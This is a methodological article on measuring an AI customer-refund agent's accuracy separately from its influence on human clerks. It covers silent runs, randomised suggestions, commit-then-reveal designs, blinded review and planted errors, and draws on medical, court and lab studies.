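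Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect copying without knowing the right answers. At the refund desk, the shop would ask a popular chatbot for its answer to each request and group the requests that the chatbot would settle with store credit. It would then compare two clerks who have both handled requests from that group. If the clerks think for themselves, they will agree more often about the same request than about two different requests, because each is responding to the details of the case. If they copy the chatbot, they will answer "store credit" every time and will therefore agree as often about different requests as about the same one. The method scores clerks by their agreement on the same request minus their agreement on different ones, so clerks who only copy score about zero.

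Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models, and found that the method worked well against simulated workers who copied on some items and answered honestly on the rest. It is much less reliable against someone who forms a view and then combines it with the chatbot's. The researchers think a company may need to verify a substantial number of answers to detect that. This limits the method's use for a silent run, because clerks who are swayed by a chatbot are probably more common than clerks who copy it blindly. The shop would also need two clerks on the same request and a good guess at which chatbot they use.

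Simpler remedies are often enough. The shop can ask clerks to tick a box when they have used a chatbot, with no penalty for doing so, and report blind agreement separately for those requests. It can also have clerks answer a few hundred sampled requests on computers without access to AI tools.

If clerks will go on using chatbots anyway, clerks with chatbots are the right baseline when the shop is deciding whether to replace them with the agent. But blind agreement with those clerks is a poor way to estimate the agent's accuracy, because they and the agent will tend to make the same mistakes.

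### How the agent's output leaks

Clerks can learn the agent's answers even when those answers are kept off the ticket. A supervisor who reviews disagreements in the morning may pass on the agent's answer when a clerk asks about cracked lids in the afternoon. If the agent writes "possible duplicate claim" in the customer's record, every clerk who opens that record can see it.

The intensive care protocol has some possible leaks of this kind. The evaluators work in the same unit as the people treating the children and could mention what they have seen. An evaluator who returns to the same bed the next day makes a new estimate before uncovering that day's curve, but probably remembers the previous one. The new estimate is therefore independent of that day's prediction, but probably not of the model's earlier predictions.

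In GEMINI's planned data flow, the gateway that handles the AI's results returns Mia's opinion only after the screening system has sent it the readers' final outcome. A refund desk can copy this by releasing the agent's answer to any shared system only after the clerk has closed the request. It should also keep the people who review the agent's log from advising clerks during the run.

Leaks show up sooner in the mistakes clerks share with the agent than in their overall agreement with it. In the silent run described earlier, clerk and agent gave the same wrong answer on 50 of 1,000 requests. If that number rises to 80 in the second month while the agent and the mix of requests stay the same, the agent's answers have probably begun to influence the clerks.

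### When the agent sees a harm that nobody else has seen

Suppose the customer's photograph shows scorch marks beside the plug as well as a cracked lid. The clerk looks at the lid, grants £8 and closes the request. The agent's hidden answer is to tell the customer to stop using the kettle. Keeping that answer hidden would protect the data but leave the customer without the warning.

The stakes are higher in hospitals. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 examinations for bleeding inside the skull. Of the 176 confirmed bleeds, at least one of the three programs flagged eight that two radiologists had both missed. In a live silent run, those eight results would have been logged but not shown to staff while the patients were still in the hospital's care.

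Some hospitals keep the whole run silent. In *Systematic prioritisation* (title shortened), the researchers ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode, then reviewed its findings on anonymised data without acting on any of them.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives patient safety as the reason for running silently, which is a good reason when a tool is unproven. If surgeons had acted on the faulty Toronto kidney model's warnings, they would have put healthy infants through needless tests. Silence protects people from the agent's mistakes, but this justification weakens once there is some evidence that the agent's warnings are worth checking.

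GEMINI's researchers had such evidence from testing Mia on four years of old mammograms and then in shadow mode. During the evaluation, they showed staff Mia's findings only when the human readers had made a final decision not to recall a woman and Mia would have recalled her. Staff held her result for up to 72 hours, and experienced readers looked at the mammogram again with Mia's findings. Lip and colleagues report that these reviews took place three days a week and led to about two extra appointments a week. The reviews found 11 additional cancers among 10,889 women, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Integration in Breast Cancer Screening Increases Detection Rate, Reduces Work Burden*. One of those women told the University of Aberdeen that her tumour would otherwise have gone unnoticed until her next mammogram three years later, or until she could feel it.

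Showing the AI's suggestions this way did little to distort the human baseline, because the readers had already recorded their decisions. It also improved the measurement of the AI, since the 11 cancers would otherwise have counted as false alarms, at least until the women developed symptoms. The 10.4% rise in detection implies that routine reading had found about 106 cancers, so 11 more is a substantial correction.

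However, the study can't count the cancers that everyone missed, because nobody re-examined the women whom both the readers and Mia had passed. The researchers also simulated workflows that would have recalled a few women whom neither the readers nor the extra review recalled, an expected 0.3% of screens. Nobody examined those women, so *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* treats the detection rate for these workflows as a lower bound. Over a longer run, readers might also become less careful because they know a second check will follow.

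GEMINI's planners avoided one further gap by reviewing Mia's warnings at the more sensitive of two thresholds. These included every warning at the stricter threshold, so the planners could work out the results for both from one set of reviews.

It matters who sorts the real warnings from the false ones. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a radiologist employed by the software's vendor first reviewed the cases where the AI disagreed with the hospital's report. Only the cases this radiologist considered important went back to the hospitals' own radiologists. This saves the hospital considerable work, but it lets the vendor's employee decide which of the product's warnings the customer sees. A company that also wants to count false alarms should have its own staff check a sample of the rejected cases.

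Clinical trials have long allowed the trial team to reveal which treatment a participant is getting when that person may be coming to harm. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, advises limiting this to the one participant and setting out the circumstances and procedure in advance. A silent run can follow the same rule. Before it starts, the shop lists the harms that justify breaking silence, such as a dangerous product or a threat of self-harm in a message. Someone other than the clerk checks the agent's warnings about these harms every day, after the clerk has closed the request, and contacts the customer if a warning is sound. The log keeps the clerk's original answer for the comparison and notes that the shop intervened. The reviewer shouldn't tell the whole desk what the agent caught, or the clerks will start looking for the same problems.

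A list of harms doesn't help if nobody opens the log until the end of the month. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) write in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* that researchers who continuously collect data on participants have a duty to monitor for adverse events and intervene. A shop with a warning in its own system arguably has a duty too, even if it chose not to read the warning.

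### Telling staff about the run

Keeping the run secret is a bad way to stop clerks from competing with the agent. Clerks tend to find out, from an IT ticket or a talkative supervisor, and they will then trust neither the agent nor the company. The run also records how each clerk decides, which is another reason to tell them. Staff who know about the run can report a leak or explain an odd disagreement.

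Medical teams have generally found ways to be open. At the Toronto hospital, the trainees learn about the model and the study's aims at the town hall, and the researchers answer their questions before anyone signs up. The ethics board waived consent from patients because the trial doesn't alter their care and asking each one would be impracticable. In GEMINI, which could alter a woman's care, the organisers sent a leaflet with every invitation and let women opt out, and fewer than 1% did. Such openness is not yet routine in published work, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found relatively little discussion of how researchers involved the people affected.

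In the European Union, what an employer must tell staff depends on how it uses the log. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work, although that duty has not yet taken effect. An agent that only settles refunds would not normally be high-risk under the Act's employment category. A system that monitors and evaluates individual workers can be, so using the agent's answers to grade clerks could bring the run within the rules. Data protection law already applies. If the log links answers to named clerks, it contains personal data, and the employer has to tell them what it collects and why. Larger employers must also inform and consult staff representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, which could well include handing refunds to an agent. National rules can go further. In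 Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees.

The notice can be short, but it should give the dates of the run, what the log records, who can read it, when someone will break silence, and what decision the results will inform. It does not need to list the requests that a supervisor will mark. If the shop also promises not to use the log in appraisals, and keeps the promise, clerks have less reason to compete with the agent or to hide that they use a chatbot.

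## Designs that separate the agent's quality from its influence

Once the clerks know about the run, the shop still has to choose who sees the agent's answers, on which requests and when. Those choices determine whether the shop can measure the agent's quality separately from its influence on the clerks.

| Design | What the shop can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run, then visible run | Blind agreement, then the rise once clerks see suggestions | Other things change between the two periods |
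| Suggestions on a random half of requests | The rise within the same weeks | Clerks carry habits over to the hidden requests |
| Suggestions for randomly chosen clerks or teams | The same rise, with less carryover | Needs far more data |
| A small random share hidden permanently | Whether clerks' reliance grows after the rollout | Wide margins of error |
| Clerk answers first, then sees the agent's answer | Blind agreement and switching on the same request | People switch less once they have committed |
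| Suggestions from clerks and agent, unlabelled | Whose suggestions need more correction | No unaided answers |
| Planted wrong suggestions on old requests | How often clerks adopt mistakes | Clerks know it is a test |

### A silent run followed by a visible one

The simplest design hides the agent's answers for, say, four weeks and shows them for the next four. The silent weeks give blind agreement (*a*) with clerks who have never seen a suggestion, and the rise in agreement during the visible weeks estimates the suggestions' influence. The agent has to stay the same throughout. If the vendor updates it halfway, the shop should run the new version on the requests from the silent weeks and recalculate *a*.

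The rise in agreement also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. Suppose clerks working alone match the agent on 65% of ordinary returns and 45% of claims for damaged goods. If damaged goods make up a quarter of requests in the silent weeks, *a* is 60%. If they make up half of requests in the visible weeks, clerks working alone would have matched the agent on only 55%. Visible agreement of 80% would then be a measured rise of 20 points, although showing the suggestions added 25.

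Running the visible weeks first fails because the suggestions would still affect the clerks' answers in the silent weeks. A break might restore the unaided baseline, as it may have done for the Norwegian colonoscopy doctors, but there is no evidence on how long the break would need to be at a refund desk. A shop that starts with a silent run can always show the suggestions later.

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs researchers' models on live hospital records at Stanford. The team silently deployed 12 models that predict laboratory results and found that live performance differed from estimates based on old records, so they recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results. The software can also randomize whether a model's output is displayed. A company that has built a silent run can already hide its agent's answers, so it can also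 randomize when staff see them.

### Showing suggestions at random

When a request arrives, the software randomly shows the agent's answer to the clerk or hides it, and records which. The requests with hidden answers and those with visible answers then come from the same weeks, with the same mix of complaints and the same clerks.

Suppose the shop does this with 1,000 requests. On the 500 hidden ones, clerk and agent match 60% of the time. The margin of error for a share *p* of *n* requests is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 4 percentage points either way here. On the 500 shown, they match 80% of the time, with a margin of about 3.5 points. The margin for the 20-point difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 5.5 points.

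If clerks never abandon an answer they share with the agent (*r* = 0), the adoption rate is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and the true rate could plausibly be about 0.1 higher or lower. If *r* is above zero, the adoption rate must be higher. For example, clerks who abandon 5% of shared answers lose 3 percentage points of agreement, so they must adopt about 58% of the differing suggestions to reach 80% agreement. The two cases can't be distinguished with this design, because no clerk answers the same request both with and without the suggestion.

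Managers will be tempted to hide fewer requests, since hidden ones don't benefit from the agent. With only 100 hidden requests, the margin of error on blind agreement is nearly 10 points. Even with the other 900 shown, the shop would know only that suggestions raise agreement by between 10 and 30 points. Halving the margin on blind agreement would take four times as many hidden requests.

Carryover is the main weakness, because each clerk sees suggestions on half of their requests. The shop can instead randomise clerks, so that each one sees either every suggestion or none. This reduces precision, since 50 requests handled by one clerk give less information about clerks in general than 50 handled by 50 clerks. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, measures this loss, where *m* is the number of requests per clerk and ρ is the share of the variation in agreement that comes from differences between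 clerks. With 50 requests per clerk and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The 500 requests in each group then give only as much information as about 145 independent ones, and the margin of error on the difference grows from 5.5 points to about 10.

Randomising whole teams also stops clerks from passing on the agent's answers to colleagues in the other group. But with only two teams, the shop can't tell the effect of the suggestions from the effect of a stricter supervisor. A staggered start helps, with every team beginning in a silent run and then switching permanently to visible suggestions, in random order and a few weeks apart. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. During the changeover, the shop can compare teams that have switched with teams that haven't in the same week, and each team with its own silent weeks.

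Some companies show a suggestion only when the agent's confidence passes a threshold. Corbin and colleagues point out that this allows a regression discontinuity design, which needs no random assignment. Requests just above and just below the threshold are much alike, so a jump in agreement at that point is probably the effect of showing the suggestion. The estimate applies only to requests near the threshold and may not hold for those where the agent is very confident.

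### Keeping a share of requests hidden

After the run, when suggestions have become part of the job, the shop can keep hiding them on a small random share of requests. If its desk handles 2,000 requests a month and hides suggestions on 5% of them, it gets 100 unaided answers a month. That is too few for a reliable monthly figure, but four months of answers together give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

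Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90% over half a year while agreement on the hidden requests stays at 60%. From the acceptance rate alone, the shop would probably conclude that the agent had improved. The hidden requests let it see that the clerks now adopt about 75% of the suggestions that differ from what they would have chosen themselves, up from 50%. If a suggestion saves a minute, hiding 100 a month costs £50 in clerks' time at £30 an hour.

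Agreement on the hidden requests may also rise, say to 66%, because the agent has improved or because the clerks have started to make the same decisions it does. To check which, the shop can run the current agent on the requests from the original silent run. If it still matches those old answers 60% of the time, the clerks have probably changed. The hidden requests also need a note on the screen, such as "no suggestion: sampled for checking". Without one, a clerk may take the blank space to mean that the agent found nothing wrong.

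### Why someone has to mark the answers blind

Agreement rose from 60% to 80% at both of the desks described earlier, but the rise made one less accurate than unaided clerks and the other more accurate. To find out whether suggestions made its own clerks more or less accurate, the shop needs a supervisor to judge the answers without knowing which ones followed a suggestion, who gave them or what the agent proposed. A supervisor who sees that the agent suggested store credit and the clerk accepted it is as open to anchoring as the clerk was.

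Accuracy usually changes less than agreement does, so it takes more data to measure. With 500 marked requests in each group, the desk that improved from 75% to 82% gained 7 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The desk that fell from 75% to 72.5% lost 2.5 points, well within its margin of 5.5. The shop would need about 2,400 marked requests in each group to reduce that margin to 2.5 points.

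Comparing the clerks with the agent on the hidden requests takes less marking. Where their answers match, both are right or both are wrong, so those requests can't affect which is ahead. The supervisor could have marked only the 400 disagreements in the silent run of 1,000, with the two outcomes unlabelled and in random order, and found the clerks ahead by 50. The shop should still have some matching requests marked, to learn how often clerk and agent make the same mistake.

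### When only some decisions can be checked

Sometimes the right answer becomes known later only if the clerk decides a certain way. Suppose a customer claims that a parcel never arrived. If the clerk pays, the courier's records may later show that the claim was false. If the clerk refuses, nobody looks into it, and the shop never learns whether the customer was honest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

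*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a randomised comparison can separate an agent's quality from its influence. It compares three ways of deciding: a person alone, a person with the AI's recommendation, and the AI alone. At the refund desk, the comparison would start with 1,000 lost-parcel claims, with the agent's answer shown on screen for a random half.

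| | Suggestion hidden (500) | Suggestion shown (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, and the claim was honest | 360 | 355 |
| Paid, and the claim turned out to be false | 40 | 25 |
| Refused, so the truth is unknown | 100 | 120 |

With suggestions, the clerks paid 15 fewer false claims and five fewer honest ones. The software divided the claims at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of honest claims. The clerks must therefore have refused about five more honest claims with suggestions than without. The shop can work out this difference without knowing how many honest claims the clerks refused in either group.

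If both mistakes are equally serious, the suggestions prevented 10 mistakes on balance. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the costs differ. If refusing an honest customer is ℓ times as bad as paying a false claim, the change in total loss is −15 + 5ℓ, so the suggestions do more harm than good once ℓ is above 3. (In groups of 500, chance alone could easily produce differences this small, so a real shop would need many more claims.)

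The method relies on four assumptions:

- The draw is random, or depends only on things the shop has recorded, such as the type of claim.
- Every type of claim has some chance of being shown with a suggestion and some chance of being shown without one.
- The suggestion affects the outcome only through the clerk's decision. A clerk who tells the customer "our system has flagged your claim" breaks this assumption, because the customer may react to that.
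- A suggestion on one claim doesn't change the clerk's decision on another, so there is no carryover.

The method gives only a range for how the agent would perform alone. Suppose the clerks refused 100 claims in the hidden group and the agent would have paid 30 of them. The agent would have avoided 30 of the clerks' mistakes if all 30 customers were honest, or made 30 mistakes that the clerks avoided if all 30 were lying. The range is narrower when the clerks and the agent agree more often, and having two groups can narrow it further. The shop can calculate such a range for any agent whose answers it can generate for these claims, including a competitor's agent that no clerk has seen.

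Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A scoring formula, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The trial randomized whether the judge received the recommendation in 1,891 cases.

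The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases when the judge didn't see its recommendation and in 75.5% when the judge did, a rise of 5.6 points with a margin of error of about 4. Assuming that seeing the recommendation never led the judge to abandon an answer the two already shared, the judge adopted it in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, a lower rate than in the labelling experiments. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of AI in the courts, also describes at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

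The judge's error rate stayed the same despite the extra agreement, and the formula alone would have demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Llama 3, an openly available language model that the researchers tested on the same cases, was also harsher than the judge. A visible run would have produced only the 75.5% figure, which looks like a modest success for the formula.

These are interim results from one county, and the formula is much simpler than an agent. The assumption about carryover is also open to doubt, because a judge who has learned how the formula treats young men with two prior arrests could apply that knowledge in cases without a recommendation. The researchers kept only each person's first arrest, which helps, and cite evidence consistent with the assumption.

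### Asking for an answer first

In commit-then-reveal, the clerk chooses an outcome, and the software locks it before showing the agent's answer. The clerk can then keep or change the first answer, and the log stores both the first and final answers. Comparing the first answers with the agent's gives blind agreement. The changes show how often clerks adopt a differing suggestion (*s*) and how often they abandon an answer that matched the agent's (*r*). The Toronto trainees who estimated a child's risk before uncovering the model's curve followed this procedure.

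*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing the AI's output from the start with showing it only after a provisional diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's output at once. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to see the output and could then revise their diagnosis.

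Those eight changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions. They switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, and at most five changes were away from the AI's answer, so *r* was practically zero.

This 5% can't be used as the adoption rate for an ordinary visible run. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to an answer first. The second group's rate before seeing the flag works out at about 61%. Seeing the flag first therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap between 61% and full agreement, while seeing it afterwards closed about a tenth. These figures are rough because each group had so few radiologists, but they suggest that people are much harder to influence once they have recorded an answer. A shop that plans to put suggestions on the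 form before clerks decide would underestimate their influence if it tested them by having clerks decide first.

Accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. The researchers measured accuracy against labels that 10 to 13 other radiologists had made independently. On the findings with the most reliable labels, radiologists who saw the AI output first were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

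Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the procedure didn't take longer, but it was less popular. Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also rated it lower on whether it made them faster, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people resent reopening a question they have just settled.

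A recent trial with a language model had a more favourable result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. For 27 doctors, the model gave its opinion first. The other 43 first wrote their own assessment using ordinary references such as medical databases, then gave it to the model for a second opinion. Two graders scored the answers without knowing which group each came from or whether a person or the model had written it.

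| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without the model | 75% |
| Doctors' final answers, model's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors' final answers, model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate group of unaided doctors and used the first answers of the second-opinion group as the baseline. Knowing that help was coming doesn't seem to have made these doctors put less effort into their first answers. Doctors without AI in an earlier study of the same cases had a median score of 74%, almost the same as the baseline in this trial.

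The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Doctors in the second-opinion group improved their score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. They used the advice more than the veterinary radiologists had, perhaps because the model discussed their reasoning instead of only flagging findings.

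Doctors who got the model's opinion second took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631, a difference that could also be chance. Six of them didn't follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. Excluding those six raised the average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. In the second-opinion group, 98% said they enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of the other group. These doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, so refund clerks may be less enthusiastic.

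The trial also exposed an easy mistake to make in a commit-then-reveal run. The second-opinion doctors pasted in their own answers with the case, although the model was supposed to analyse the case independently, and the model anchored on those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in its input and 3% of the time when they weren't. At the refund desk, the software should therefore store the agent's answer before the clerk's answer exists, or at least keep the clerk's answer out of the agent's input. Otherwise, agreement caused by anchoring will look like skill. The software should also enforce the order of the steps, because some people will skip a step that only the instructions require.

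### Hiding who made the suggestion

Another design shows staff a suggestion without saying where it came from. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* used this design for left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. Normally a sonographer, the specialist who records the heart ultrasound, measures it first, and a cardiologist checks and corrects the reading. In the trial, the first reading came from either a sonographer or an AI, chosen at random, and the cardiologist was not told which.

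According to Stanford HAI's *Proving AI in the Clinic* (2023), the AI delivered its tracings through the same reporting software as the sonographers, because the researchers expected some doctors to defer to an AI and others to compete with it. This hid the source from the cardiologists, whose guesses about it had a blinding index of 0.088, where 0 means no better than chance.

The cardiologists changed the reading by more than 5% in 16.8% of the cases read by the AI and 27.2% of those read by the sonographers. Corrections large enough to cross a treatment threshold, such as the one for implanting a defibrillator, were also rarer for the AI, at 1.3% compared with 3.1%.

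The cardiologists probably anchored on the first reading, so both correction rates are likely to be too low. But they didn't know whether the AI or a sonographer had made that reading, so the effect should have been similar for both, and the comparison between the rates is still fair. The researchers also compared the final readings with an independent one, made earlier by a cardiologist for each video. The final readings differed from it by an average of 6.29 points when they began with the AI's reading and 7.23 when they began with a sonographer's. The trial excluded 274 of 3,769 studies because of poor image quality, where an AI might do worse. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review, describes a later pilot of 40 studies that included poor images, in which the AI's readings still agreed well with the cardiologists' reference.

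A refund desk could copy this design by having the agent make the first suggestion on half of the requests and a clerk on the other half. A second clerk would review both in the same form. The design takes an additional clerk's time on half of the requests and doesn't produce any unaided answers, so the shop can't use it to calculate blind agreement or the adoption rate. It also can't show how clerks behave when they know that a suggestion comes from a machine, as they will in daily use. Hiding the source should be easy for a choice among five outcomes but much harder for emails, since a long, polished apology reveals that the agent wrote it. The shop should ask reviewers to guess the source and check how often they are right.

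### Planting wrong suggestions

The designs so far all depend on the agent's natural mistakes, and a good agent may make too few to show whether clerks catch them. The shop can instead replay old requests with known answers and include some suggestions it knows are wrong, without affecting any customers.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used planted mistakes to test ways of making people think harder about an AI's suggestions. The experiment asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but was set up to pick out the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion, depending on their group.

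| When the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 27% | 48% |

Without AI, participants got only 49% of these questions right, so seeing the AI's mistakes immediately lowered their accuracy by 41 points. The obstacles roughly halved that loss. All three were about equally effective, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than having to wait.

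Across all questions, the obstacles made almost no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without, compared with 42% when they had no AI. Participants rated the versions with obstacles as more complex, and they tended to follow more of the AI's mistakes in the versions they liked and trusted more. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from the obstacles, so a company can't assume a forced pause will help every clerk equally.

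The shop could test how often clerks adopt wrong suggestions by reusing the agent's mistakes from the silent run. These are better test material than invented errors, which may be too obvious or too subtle. In the silent run, the agent was wrong on 300 of 1,000 refund requests, and clerks working alone gave the same wrong answer on 50 of those, or 17%. The shop could show 100 of the agent's mistakes, mixed in with correct suggestions, to clerks who hadn't handled those requests. If the clerks adopted 45, give or take about 10, subtracting the 17% would leave roughly 28 percentage points due to the suggestions.

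The proportion of wrong suggestions also matters, because a clerk who meets a mistake on every third or fourth request soon learns to check everything. If an agent is wrong on 2% of requests, a replay with the same error rate would need 5,000 requests to include 100 mistakes, so most companies will have to add mistakes more often than they occur in real work. Clerks should know that some suggestions in the replay are wrong, but that also makes them more careful than usual. The replay will therefore probably underestimate how many mistakes they miss on a busy afternoon.
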